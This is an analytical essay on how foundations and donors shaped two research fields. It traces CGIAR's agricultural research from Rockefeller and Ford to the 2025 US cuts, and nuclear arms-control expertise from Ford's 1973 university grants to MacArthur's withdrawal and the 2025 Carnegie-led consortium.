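The Rockefeller Foundation started its Mexican Agricultural Program in 1943 to raise the country's farm output. Its best-known scientist was Norman Borlaug, a plant pathologist who bred high-yielding wheat. In 1960 Rockefeller and Ford set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The Mexican work grew into the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT, its Spanish acronym). The development journal Rural 21 dates CIMMYT to 1963, but other sources often give 1966, because the centre took its lasting form as an international body that year.

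Two centres for tropical crops followed, CIAT in Colombia and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in Nigeria. CIAT came out of a 1966 report by Lowell Hardin, an economist and Ford programme officer, and Lewis Roberts, a Rockefeller agronomist, who proposed a centre for the lowland tropics. CIAT counts 1967 as its first year (CIAT 2025).

The rice institute set the pattern for later centres. It put scientists from several disciplines to work on one crop, under a board with members from the host country and abroad. Their new varieties produced much more grain from fertiliser and water than the old ones did. In March 1968 William Gaud, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), called the harvests a "Green Revolution", in contrast to a communist "red" one. By 1975, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, high-yielding varieties made up more than half of the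 wheat and rice planted across Asia.

The two foundations gave the four centres $2.3 million in 1969. Ford had been spending several times that much each year on area studies, so the existing centres were still affordable, but the foundations could not afford to repeat the model for every important crop and climate. In a 1970 report on beans, peas and other legumes, Roberts told donors to accept his proposals only if they would fund them for at least fifteen years. CGIAR received $5.6 billion over its first three decades, an average of about $180 million a year, which no foundation of the time would have wanted to provide alone.

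Unger (2014) argues in *Present at the Creation* that the foundations gained political influence out of proportion to their size, partly because their projects often led larger public organisations to start similar ones. In this case, the foundations planned for public organisations to follow them.

### The meetings at Bellagio

In April 1969 Rockefeller invited the heads of the main development agencies to its villa at Bellagio. Guests came from the World Bank, two UN bodies (the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Development Programme), regional banks and the aid agencies of six rich countries. Will Myers, a Rockefeller vice president, told them that the new harvests had only delayed the danger of famine. Without large further gains, he said, the world could be "engulfed in a sea of famine" by the end of the century, a fear that also drove the population programmes.

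Hardin argued that once a country grew enough food, its difficulties would lie in markets, trade and distribution, and that people "left behind" by the new farming could threaten political stability. He asked whether aid should stick to scientific and technical problems, and proposed a social science think tank that governments could consult.

According to Mueller's history of these meetings, *Solving “Second-Generation Development Problems”*, that opening had closed by February 1970. Lower-level agency staff met at the villa to rank research needs and concentrated on crops and regions that still lacked better technology. In April the agency heads discussed new institutes, including one for dry-land farming. They wanted the foundations to make sure any new centre was well managed, so Rockefeller and Ford could expect to keep some influence after others took over most of the funding.

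After another meeting in New York that December, the World Bank and the two UN bodies sponsored the new group, which first met formally in Washington in May 1971. Robert McNamara, the Bank's president, had promised to help raise the money and did. A fairly small circle of officials and agricultural experts had therefore chosen crop research over economic reform before CGIAR existed.

### How the consortium worked

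CGIAR began with 18 members and no charter or legal identity. *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), an evaluation by the World Bank's independent review unit, describes its founding principles: each donor decided what to fund, each centre had its own board, and the members settled common business by consensus. A Technical Advisory Committee of outside experts recommended how to divide the money among centres and programmes, and reviewed the work. Most of the income was core funding.

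The World Bank acted as donor of last resort. Other donors chose what to fund first, and the Bank then made up the difference between their gifts and what the committee had recommended, so individual donors could have favourites without distorting the whole programme much.

The committee's first chairman, the Australian economist John Crawford, defined international research as work of wide concern, free from the "political dictates of any one Government". The group's first new centre, for crops of the semi-arid tropics, opened in India in 1972 with money from eleven governments, several international bodies and the American foundations. Hostility to the United States was growing in India, and Indira Gandhi's government could accept an international centre more easily than an American one.

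Groundnuts are a good test of who controlled the research agenda. In spring 1971 a review panel that included the World Bank, the foundations and donor countries gave them low priority, because farmers grew them mostly for export and many other laboratories already studied them. In 1973 the advisory committee asked four specialists to reconsider the crop. They recommended an international programme, mainly because breeders needed a large collection of cultivated and wild types that no national station could assemble, and the centre in India took up the work. One of the four was an economist at that centre and the others had made careers in groundnuts, so their recommendation was unsurprising. Still, scientists had reversed a ranking that donors had helped to set. Mueller adds that donors and foundations had already decided which kinds of problem counted as international.

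### The growth of restricted funding

The arrangement lasted about twenty years. Donors restricted 36 percent of CGIAR's funding to purposes they chose in 1992 and 57 percent in 2001, with most of the increase coming after 1998. Total funding fell by about 15 percent in real terms over that period, so unrestricted funding shrank by more than two-fifths.

A funding crisis in 1993–94 led the World Bank to stop filling the gaps left by other donors and start matching their contributions, so its money reinforced their preferences instead of correcting for them. Suppose the advisory committee of scientists recommends $10 million each for rice breeding and soil research, and other donors give $9 million for rice and $5 million for soils. If the Bank used $6 million to fill the gaps, it would add $1 million to rice and $5 million to soils, and both would get the recommended amount. If it matched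 the other donors in proportion, rice would get about $12.9 million and soils about $7.1 million.

CGIAR also widened its "agreed" research agenda to include projects the committee had considered less important. This helped centres raise money, but it left the committee with little to decide. The World Bank evaluators concluded that the system had gone from "science-driven" to "donor-driven".

Spending on work to raise farm productivity fell by about 45 percent in real terms between 1992 and 2001, or 6.5 percent a year, while spending on policy and the environment rose. The evaluators said this happened because voters in some donor countries disliked the Green Revolution, environmental groups had gained influence, and poor countries' own research services were so weak that donors asked the international centres to do local work. The centres' seed collections, some 600,000 samples of crop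 plants and their relatives, suffered from poor funding because they were useful to everyone and no particular donor's project.

The Bank's managers accepted that restricted grants had diverted some centres from their core research. But they thought it too sweeping to call CGIAR less focused, because several panels of outside experts had urged it to work on natural resources. This is a fair objection to blaming the donors for the whole change. Intensive farming had put pressure on soils and water, so a committee with complete control of the money would probably have moved some of it to that work too, though it probably would not have let the seed collections run down.

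CGIAR later created a common fund to reverse the trend. Its aims, according to CGIAR (2016), included more predictable funding over five to ten years and a larger unrestricted share. Donors can now pay into one of three "windows". Window 1 supports the whole research portfolio, Window 2 supports a particular programme, and Window 3 supports a project that the funder defines. Donors can also bypass the fund and give a centre a direct (bilateral) grant.

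In 2023, Window 3 and bilateral grants made up 61 percent of revenue. Funders could also direct some of their Window 1 money to particular initiatives that year, so this share understates the restrictions. For 2026, CGIAR (2025) budgeted $201.7 million in new money for Windows 1 and 2, of which funders had earmarked 46 percent. It also expected $9.7 million from a 2 percent charge on Window 3 and bilateral grants, which implies about $485 million in such grants. CGIAR would be free to allocate about $104 million of the $687 million total, or 15 percent, across its research.

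| Year | Share tied to donors' choices | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 36% | Restricted funding, by CGIAR's definition at the time |
| 2001 | 57% | The same |
| 2023 | 61% | Window 3 and bilateral grants |
| 2026 (budget) | About 84% | Window 3, bilateral grants and earmarked pooled money |

The last two rows use different definitions. Under the 2023 definition, the 2026 figure would be about 71 percent. The 2026 estimate is also rough, because some grants are exempt from the charge. But the trend is clear enough, and the common fund has not reversed it.

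### One CGIAR and the Gates Foundation

Reformers had long wanted a single organisation. A 1998 review recommended creating a central legal entity, partly to handle patents and dealings with companies, but the members rejected it a year later. The One CGIAR reform revived the idea around 2020 by proposing to merge fifteen legally independent centres. Global Issues' *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of Influence* (2020) reported that the push came from some of the largest funders, notably the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments. It agreed that reform was overdue but raised concerns about the funders' approach.

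The centres remained separate legal bodies instead of fully merging, and signed an agreement to work as an integrated partnership. CGIAR abolished Window 2 as part of the reform, then brought it back in 2025. It also replaced its System Board with an Integrated Partnership Board in October 2024, according to its *Audited Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025). By mid-2026 it had announced another new board.

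One part of the reform, pooled funding, did help the scientists. Contributions to the pool reached a ten-year high of $323 million in 2023, 71 percent more than in 2020. CGIAR also now sets aside a fixed sum for the seed collections before dividing the rest of Window 1, which gives some protection to the work that suffered most from restricted grants.

The Gates Foundation now has roughly the place that Rockefeller and Ford once had. CGIAR's *System Council Funder / Temporary Voting Seat Reconciliation* (2025) lists the funders that qualified for votes on its council from January 2026, mostly because of how much they had paid. The United States comes first and Gates second. Gates is the only foundation on the list; Rockefeller and Ford, which helped found CGIAR, do not appear.

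Gates's share of funding is larger at some centres than across CGIAR as a whole. CIMMYT received $135.1 million in grants in 2023, according to Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*. Gates provided $40.9 million and USAID $34.7 million, so two American funders supplied 56 percent. We can't tell from these figures whether Gates has used this position to change any centre's research, but its support for One CGIAR shows it was willing to press for changes in how the centres were run.

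### The American cuts

CGIAR had a warning in the 2010s that it could lose sponsors, when the World Bank proposed internally to phase out its contribution. The Bank kept paying only after the United States pressed it to (The Hagstrom Report, *World Bank continues CGIAR funding only after U.S. push to maintain it*). The United States withdrew a decade later.

USAID spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science before the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Roughly a third went to 17 laboratories at American universities, and all but one received orders to stop work. At the University of Illinois, a laboratory that was breeding soybeans for West African farmers closed and laid off 30 people. These details come from the Pulitzer Center's *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026), which also reports a $60 million gap in CIMMYT's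 budget. The gap is far larger than the amount USAID gave the centre in 2023, so it presumably includes later grants or more than one year's funding.

In November 2025 the State Department promised CIMMYT a single payment of $32 million from a special fund for countering Chinese influence. Mexican officials had worried publicly that China might offer support on condition that the centre move closer to China. Like area studies during the Cold War, the centre had kept part of its American funding for reasons that had little to do with its research.

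Congressional negotiators agreed in January 2026 to provide $175 million for agricultural research. But by July the administration was remaking the university laboratories around American interests, according to *Inside the 'America First' makeover of a global hunger program* (Horn-Muller, 2026).

Other donors were also cutting back. *Agrifood science in transition* (2025), from CGIAR's own food policy institute, IFPRI, put the fall in official aid at 7.1 percent in 2024 and projected another 7.9 percent in 2025, about 14 percent over the two years. CGIAR's budget for new pooled money fell by a third, from $300.6 million in 2025 to $201.7 million in 2026. Expected project grants stayed almost level, so the cuts fell hardest on the money CGIAR could direct itself.

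The centres have kept operating so far. CIAT and Bioversity International, which share a management as the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, carried out $188 million of work in 2025 on $177 million of revenue, according to the Alliance's *Finances*. Their reserves would cover 86 days, down from 110 in 2024 (*Alliance Finances*). Britain, Denmark, Belgium, Canada and others promised over $142 million at the UN climate conference in Brazil, as Murigi reported for a Kenyan science news service, and Gates and the Netherlands had paid some of their 2026 contributions in advance. In May 2026, Zandstra's *Update on Funding, Donor Relations, and Business Development* described CGIAR's search for new philanthropists, donors in emerging economies and investment finance.

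A field with one patron could not have survived the United States' withdrawal so easily. The other donors stayed, as financial independence requires, but they were too few, or not willing enough, to replace what the United States had given.

### What the seeds did

Plant breeding is CGIAR's strongest claim to success. The World Bank's evaluators concluded that research to raise productivity had substantially reduced poverty. The research created jobs, raised farm incomes, lowered food prices and spared land that farmers would otherwise have ploughed. A review of five decades of agricultural science, cited by the Pulitzer Center, estimated that each dollar of research returned more than ten dollars in economic benefits.

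To calculate such a ratio, researchers have to estimate how much farmers would have grown without the new varieties, then put a value on the difference. A few very successful projects can also mask many failures in an average, which does not show who benefited. When rice gets cheaper, a landless family gains, but a farmer still growing the old variety gets less for the crop.

The comparison is harder still because seeds, water and fertiliser work together. Take some invented yields for a single hectare:

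| | Old seed | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| Little water or fertiliser | 1.0 tonne | 1.1 tonnes |
| Plenty of both | 1.4 tonnes | 2.0 tonnes |

The new seed adds 0.6 tonnes for a farmer who can buy the inputs and 0.1 for one who can't. Comparing the first harvest with the last would attribute a full tonne to the seed, including the 0.4 that water and fertiliser would have added anyway. So the adoption figures for Asia in 1975 show how fast the seeds spread, but not how much they added to yields or incomes. There is good evidence that breeding paid for itself many times over, but it is harder to establish how much of the rise in any one country's harvests came from the centres' seeds, and the return figure alone doesn't show this.

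### Did the founders' approach outlive them?

Many critics of the Green Revolution start from the difference between those two farmers. They say the foundations favoured technical solutions that suited people with irrigation, credit and access to markets, and that CGIAR carried this preference into places where it fitted badly. In Central America, for instance, breeders looked for a single high-yielding type of bean, although people there ate many kinds and farmed very varied land. Until the 1990s, the West African rice centre kept largely to the rice areas that colonial governments had marked out.

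Mueller's history supports part of this. Hardin's questions about markets and people left behind came up at the first Bellagio meeting, and the officials then turned most of them into plant-breeding problems. Even when the purpose changed from feeding villages to growing groundnuts for export, the method was still to have a research centre develop better seed.

The centres moved away from irrigated wheat and rice quite early. The Indian centre worked on sorghum, millet and chickpeas for farmers without irrigation, and CIMMYT bred maize for dry African regions with poor soil. Hardin's wish for more social science was also partly met, since the food policy institute, IFPRI, had revenue of $110 million in 2023. That year, the group responsible for crop breeding accounted for 26 percent of spending on CGIAR's pooled research programmes, the smallest share of the three groups.

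The later donors, if anything, worked against the founders' preference for plant breeding. The World Bank's evaluators complained that governments had taken too much money away from it, partly because their voters distrusted it. The founders' faith in research centres as the way to help poor farmers lasted longer than their preference for any particular kind of seed. The critics seem right that the choice made in 1970 was hard to undo, because by then the centres themselves were the main applicants for the money.

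### More donors, less choice

CGIAR's scientists had the most say over their work when the organisation had fewer donors. In its early decades a committee of experts set priorities, most grants were unrestricted, and the World Bank funded what other donors had neglected. By the early 2000s there were 62 members and what the evaluators called "a chaotic marketplace", in which centres had to satisfy each funder's interest in a region, a crop or its own country's researchers.

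Having many donors made the centres financially independent of their founders and gave them some protection against losing even the largest government donor. It did not by itself let them set their own research agendas, which depended on the terms of the grants and on having one large donor willing to fill gaps. A centre with twenty restricted grants can survive the loss of any one of them and still have no money for the work its own scientists consider most important.

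A proposal for CGIAR's council would tie influence more closely to payment. It would remove the limit on funders' seats, give a seat to every funder whose contributions pass a threshold, and recalculate the list of qualifying funders each year.

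## Arms-control expertise: Ford's university centres and MacArthur's withdrawal

Research on nuclear arms control never had more than a handful of main funders, and most eventually left the field. These funders often gave large grants with few conditions, whereas CGIAR had many donors but little money it could spend freely.

Arms control means negotiated limits on weapons, whereas disarmament would remove them. In the 1970s, arms control was a middle position in American politics. Hawks thought the United States could win an arms race and had no reason to negotiate. On the other side, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal argued in 1976 that the superpowers' treaties only regulated the race, since both kept adding to their arsenals while negotiating. The foundations mostly funded the arms-control position.

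### Ford's grants of 1973

Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the Eisenhower administration on disarmament, worried that arms-control experts were getting old. Most had learned the subject in or around government after the Second World War, and nobody was training successors. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president and a former Harvard dean, shared this worry. According to a story still told at Harvard, the two men sketched a solution on a napkin, over a pitcher of martinis, at an arms-control meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, who assembled the history of Harvard's centre, says only that the story might be true.

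Bundy convened a panel of consultants, and in March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Harvard got $3 million to set up the Center for Science and International Affairs, and Cornell got $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also received grants in the first round, and Stanford received one at about the same time. In its annual report, Ford gave the purpose as the training of experts and the "replenishment of the intellectual capital" of the field.

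Ford's arms-control programme grew through friendships rather than through the committees of scholars that had built area studies. Bundy made it a personal priority and avoided Ford's normal procedures, and professors who knew people at the foundation didn't have to spend long on proposals. Harvard's centre grew quickly this way, from 11 fellows in its first year to 21 in its second. More than 400 passed through it over the next 25 years, which gave Doty the successors he had wanted.

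Ford's funding also favoured experts with good connections. As President Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy had opposed informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists when Leo Szilard, a brilliant but unmanageable physicist, proposed them. At Ford, he funded similar meetings once Doty and other well-connected scientists were in charge. Szilard would have been very unlikely to get this money, but it was probably well spent, because the meetings contributed a good deal to later arms-control proposals.

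Cornell was a partial exception. Franklin Long, another chemist and a former official of the government's arms-control agency, had founded its Peace Studies Program in 1970, three years before Ford's grant. The word "peace" in the name was deliberate, and none of Ford's other university programmes used it. President Nixon had rejected Long as director of the National Science Foundation after learning that he opposed missile defences.

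### MacArthur's rude questions

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation set up its own peace and security programme in 1984. Kennette Benedict, who directed it from 1991 to 2005, describes its origins in an interview with two of the foundation's staff (Benedict, Platz and Schlater, *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*). Young people disgusted by the Vietnam War had stayed away from security studies, and those already in the field thought about little except deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent an attack. Jerry Wiesner, a member of MacArthur's board, hoped that graduate students and postdoctoral fellows would ask "rude questions" and make older colleagues reconsider their views.

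Bundy had wanted more people like the existing experts, but Wiesner wanted people who would annoy them. MacArthur therefore spread its money much more widely than Ford had. It funded fellowships at the major universities, scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, and individual journalists, activists and independent analysts. The first director, Ruth Adams, a longtime editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, helped to give away $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, an average of about $200,000 each. The recipients included Harvard, Cornell, anthropologists, sociologists, literary scholars and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers.

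MacArthur's best claim to have changed policy is the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States helped Russia to dismantle Soviet weapons. MacArthur had funded work on "cooperative security" by John Steinbruner, Janne Nolan, Ashton Carter and William Perry, who argued that rival states could gain more security by solving shared problems than by threatening each other. It also helped to fund meetings where experts explained such ideas to members of Congress, including Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who secured the money for the programme. Benedict and colleagues say the grants created the setting in which the idea could catch on. Benedict ran the grant programme herself, and the collapse of the Soviet Union would have made senators worry about unsecured warheads in any case. But the ideas were already developed when Congress needed them, which is what a foundation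 hopes for when it builds a field.

The end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for paying arms-control experts. According to the Wilson Center, Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew from nuclear security because they saw few openings for grants to change policy. According to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), the Hewlett Foundation began exploring the subject in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014; it had planned from the start to leave but had not said when. MacArthur stayed longer, but it widened its security programme to cover migration, refugees and sustainability, and it ended its general support for Cornell's programme after about 25 years.

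### Two endowments

Ford had foreseen that universities might lose interest in the subject, and it endowed both Harvard's centre and Cornell's programme. In 1997, when foundation money for security research was scarce, the Belfer family gave Harvard's centre a second endowment, and it became the Belfer Center. The centre also continued to win grants. One of its projects, Managing the Atom, received $20.4 million from MacArthur between 1987 and 2021.

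Cornell's endowment dates from December 1978, when Ford's first grant was running out. Ford offered $500,000 if the university added $250,000. The fund was meant to guarantee research, training and teaching for ten years and to support them permanently after 1988. Ford also required Cornell to give the programme $30,000 a year on top of the fund's income, and to raise that sum with inflation in line with the university's own budget.

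At a payout of 4 percent, the endowment yields:

$750,000 × 0.04 = $30,000 a year

So the promised supplement would have doubled the programme's income. To get another $30,000 from investments at the same rate, Cornell would have needed another $750,000 of capital, as much as the programme's entire endowment.

| Source of income | Per year |
|---|---|
| Ford's first grant, 1973–78 | $80,000 |
| Endowment alone, at 4% | $30,000 |
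| Endowment and promised supplement | $60,000 |

Cornell could have drawn more than 4 percent in the late 1970s, when interest rates were high, but inflation was so high that doing so would have reduced the fund's real value. Even with the supplement the university had promised, the programme would have had somewhat less money than under Ford's first grant. Without the supplement, it had less than half as much.

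Frank Rhodes, Cornell's president, accepted the terms and also promised Bundy that the university would look for additional endowment to protect the yearly income against inflation. In 1983 Judith Reppy, a member of the programme, came across this promise. Robert Barker, a vice president, then wrote in a draft memorandum that Cornell had not looked for the additional endowment and might be "delinquent".

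According to a Cornell political scientist who raised the matter with the administration in 2016, the university never paid the $30,000 supplement either. He belonged to the programme and so had an interest in the answer, but the 1983 memorandum makes his account credible. Cornell did provide office space and some administrative help, though both shrank over time. The supplement would now be worth nearly $150,000 a year, so each decade without it costs the programme about $1.5 million in today's money.

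Only Ford could have enforced the promise, by demanding its money back, but it had lost interest and never did. Bundy left in 1979, the foundation turned to social justice and education at home, and its staff forgot the terms. The professors who remembered the terms worked for the university that owed the money, so they could only ask it to keep the promise.

In 2002 MacArthur tried another approach, offering to pay for new university posts for scientists working on security policy if the universities took over the salaries afterwards. Cornell created a new post, as the grant intended, but many other universities used the money for posts they already had. Universities will agree to most conditions a funder sets, but it is much harder for them to divert a named chair with its own endowment than to break a promise about future budgets.

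### Criticising the government and criticising the funder

Arms-control scholars have been willing to attack official policy. Cornell's programme began with a study of the American air war in Indochina, in which physicists and political scientists used public sources to estimate civilian casualties and environmental damage. Its contributors opposed the war, but readers widely regarded the resulting book, published in 1972, as the most detailed and objective account of the bombing. American military academies were still assigning it decades later. Ford made its grant in 1973, although Bundy had helped to expand the war.

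In the 1980s Cornell physicists, some of them with MacArthur money, argued that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, would not work but would still be dangerous. They organised a boycott with colleagues at the University of Illinois. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top twenty physics departments had pledged not to work on the initiative.

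These cases show that the scholars were independent of the government, but the foundations favoured arms control and had no reason to object. A harder test of whether scholars could reach their own conclusions would be a case in which one rejected the aim of arms control, either from the right, by arguing that treaties weaken the United States, or from the left, by arguing that limits on nuclear weapons are a poor substitute for getting rid of them.

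Reppy and her colleague Catherine Kelleher had used a grant from the Carnegie Corporation to study the abolition of nuclear weapons, and in 2015 they asked MacArthur to support the next stage. MacArthur's staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "nuclear stability at low numbers". They did, and their 2017 report has "stability at low nuclear numbers" in its title.

The old question was how countries might give up all their weapons, while the new one assumes they will keep some. MacArthur ruled out the more radical inquiry before the research began, though it didn't tell anyone what to conclude. This account comes from the applicants and does not include the staff's reasons. It is also a little puzzling, because in the same year MacArthur adopted the goal of eliminating all material that could be used to make a nuclear weapon. A few years later it paid for a research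 network to challenge deterrence theory, but it based the network at Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had worked mostly within that theory.

Scholars can also turn a funder down. Foundations set up by Charles and David Koch, libertarian industrialists who distrusted foreign wars, spent about $25 million on university security centres between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million in 2017. Miller thought that if Harvard's scholars refused the money, it would go to less competent or less scrupulous ones. Cornell's programme had the chance to apply but declined. Reppy recalled Long's rule that one could take money from a fortune that had done harm, but only once the founder was dead. Both Kochs were then alive. The programme had a small endowment of its own, which probably made it easier to decline.

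### Who pays the think tanks

Much of the advice that reaches officials comes from think tanks, which usually have neither tenured staff nor tuition income. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined whether think tanks' funding explains why so few of them question nuclear deterrence. Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka had suggested that institutions get money and access for supporting the existing nuclear order, but not if they depart from it.

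Egeland and Pelopidas took the top forty foreign policy institutions and the top forty defence institutions from a 2017 international index. The lists overlapped, so this gave 53 institutions. They excluded seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption, which left 45. They then searched donor lists and annual reports, mostly from around 2018, for funding from companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons and from the 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, including all NATO members.

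They report that every think tank in the sample had taken such money, 58 percent from companies, 91 percent from governments and 56 percent from both. But these figures account for only 93 percent of the sample, or 42 of the 45 think tanks. The other three may have belonged to a government outright, since nine in the sample were part of a government or formally linked to one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington listed gifts totaling between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from eleven weapons companies in a single year.

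The researchers interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders to find out whether funding influenced the analysts' work. Direct censorship was rare, but one analyst had lost an entire project after the main donor objected, and another said that a government had bankrupted a think tank by withdrawing funding over its critical work on deterrence. Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry called the power to refuse future grants "the main deterrent we have".

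Egeland and Pelopidas think a third mechanism, which they call perspective filtering, matters most. Funders rarely need to change an analyst's mind, because they can choose which analysts to pay. MacArthur's advice to Reppy and Kelleher was a mild example. The analysts disagreed about whether more donors would help. One said having several funders increased intellectual freedom, while another said it obliged people to weaken their arguments until no funder could object.

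The study has serious limits as evidence of causation. If every institute takes the money, there is no unfunded group for comparison, so the case for an effect rests on thirteen interviews with people whom the researchers chose partly on other interviewees' recommendations. The researchers could not tell whether a donation went to the nuclear specialists or to colleagues working on trade. The headline figure counts a small grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry the same as a million dollars from Lockheed Martin. The researchers say their findings show that Craig and Ruzicka's idea is plausible, which seems right. In a shorter essay, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they add that they value and rely on many of these think tanks' work.

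The study also reveals little about private foundations, since only one of the four grant managers worked for one, but it is indirectly relevant to them. Foundations were among the few sources of money for analysts who wanted to avoid both arms makers and defence ministries. Each foundation that left made those funders relatively more important, because they kept giving. Between 2019 and 2023, Pentagon contractors gave $10.2 million to the Atlantic Council and $6.6 million to the Center for a New American Security, according to a count by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that the Koch and Soros foundations helped to start as a critic of American military interventions.

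### The Big Bet

Julia Stasch became head of MacArthur in 2014, when it had 18 programmes, and decided to concentrate on a few "Big Bets" that would each try to transform a field within a limited time. The nuclear bet aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb, and to eliminate existing stocks. According to the foundation's outside evaluators, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations for this purpose between October 2014 and June 2020 (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*).

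Under the plan, grants would produce good policy proposals and contacts between experts and officials. These would help to stabilise the "nuclear regime" (the treaties, institutions and habits that restrain nuclear weapons) by 2025. A stable regime would make it possible to negotiate, by 2030, an agreement that would end the production of bomb materials and remove the stocks.

Gienapp and colleagues found good evidence for the first step. Grantees had produced many credible proposals and kept talks between rival countries going. They had also contributed to some specific decisions, such as those to close a plutonium plant in South Carolina and to research fuel for American submarines that would be useless for weapons. The later steps had gone badly. The United States had pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran and two treaties with Russia, and the regime was "considerably weaker" than when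 the strategy began. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to a stable regime by 2025, or to the final goal.

They offered several possible reasons: the political climate had been terrible, the data might not have been good enough to detect the grants' influence, or the plan might have had gaps, because it never explained how reports and private meetings would change presidents' minds. The last seems the most serious. Foundation grants could improve the advice available to a government, but after 2016 the Trump administration did not want this kind of advice.

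### MacArthur's reasons and the objections

MacArthur reviewed the programme in late 2020 and decided to end it earlier than planned. It published the evaluation in February 2021 and told grantees the same month. Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge, explained in the evaluators' own terms that neither the foundation's investments nor the opportunities in the wider world offered a line of sight to the goal (Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). John Palfrey, who had succeeded Stasch, later told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation that never ends programmes can't respond to new problems or support different people (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*).

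The grantees' first objection was that the timetable had been unrealistic. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, pointed out that people had been trying to end production of bomb materials since the 1960s. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, measured progress over a longer period, noting that the world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons in the Reagan years and has fewer than 15,000 now. But most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and Tierney's figures can't show how much of it the experts brought about.

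Kimball raised a stronger objection in the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, where he found it "puzzling" that the board, having concluded it could not reach one goal, did not simply choose a better one. MacArthur had spent $460 million over three decades on many other kinds of nuclear work, and the evaluation was not designed to assess the field as a whole. It even listed openings for further grants, such as strengthening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

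The evaluation therefore supports MacArthur's claim that the bet was failing, but gives much weaker support for its decision to leave. Palfrey's argument is a better defence of that decision, since no foundation owes a field permanent support. But it does little for the grantees, who had spent five years pursuing a goal the foundation chose before it left because the goal was out of reach. Tierney said that neither he nor, as far as he knew, anyone else in the field had expected the withdrawal.

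### How much the field depended on MacArthur

To ease its exit, MacArthur gave a final $30 million, most of it between 2021 and 2023. The largest part, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations to spend largely as they chose while they looked for other donors. Smaller sums went to bringing in new people, rethinking deterrence and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power. MacArthur left more carefully than Ford had left Cornell, because it gave three years' notice and its money did not depend on anyone else's promise.

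MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of the ten had secured some replacement money, but most worried about keeping up their current work, and a couple thought that their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million on attracting such newcomers. The evaluation also acknowledged that the foundation had left at a "sensitive moment", when the risks were rising. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year after grantees learned that MacArthur was leaving.

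Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which MacArthur supplied $15 million, or 32 percent. MacArthur estimated its own share at around 45 percent, counting only money for civil-society groups. Grantees' dependence on MacArthur varied widely. The Arms Control Association, for instance, received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from the foundation. Tierney's centre was less dependent and expected to adjust. Toma also found a cluster of organisations for which MacArthur had been one of very few major funders.

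Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks, had already said it expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. On those figures, Toma put the lasting gap at only about $5 million a year. But she thought the numbers understated the damage, because MacArthur's grants had been large, flexible and spread over several years, and small restricted ones could not replace them. Her point about flexible money fits what happened at CGIAR. She also feared that experts would leave the field and not come back. Toma was writing with a grant from a fund that wanted to know whether to step in, and she argued strongly that it should.

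### After MacArthur

The Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear security. In April 2025 it launched a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium offered up to $10.2 million over two years, of which Carnegie promised up to $4 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at Carnegie before moving to Longview, told Axios that people might look back on this as the time when "this field was revitalized" (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

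The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and in January 2026 chose twelve, or about 2.4 percent, for grants worth $5.44 million in total (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026)). Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but given those odds a young researcher might reasonably choose another subject.

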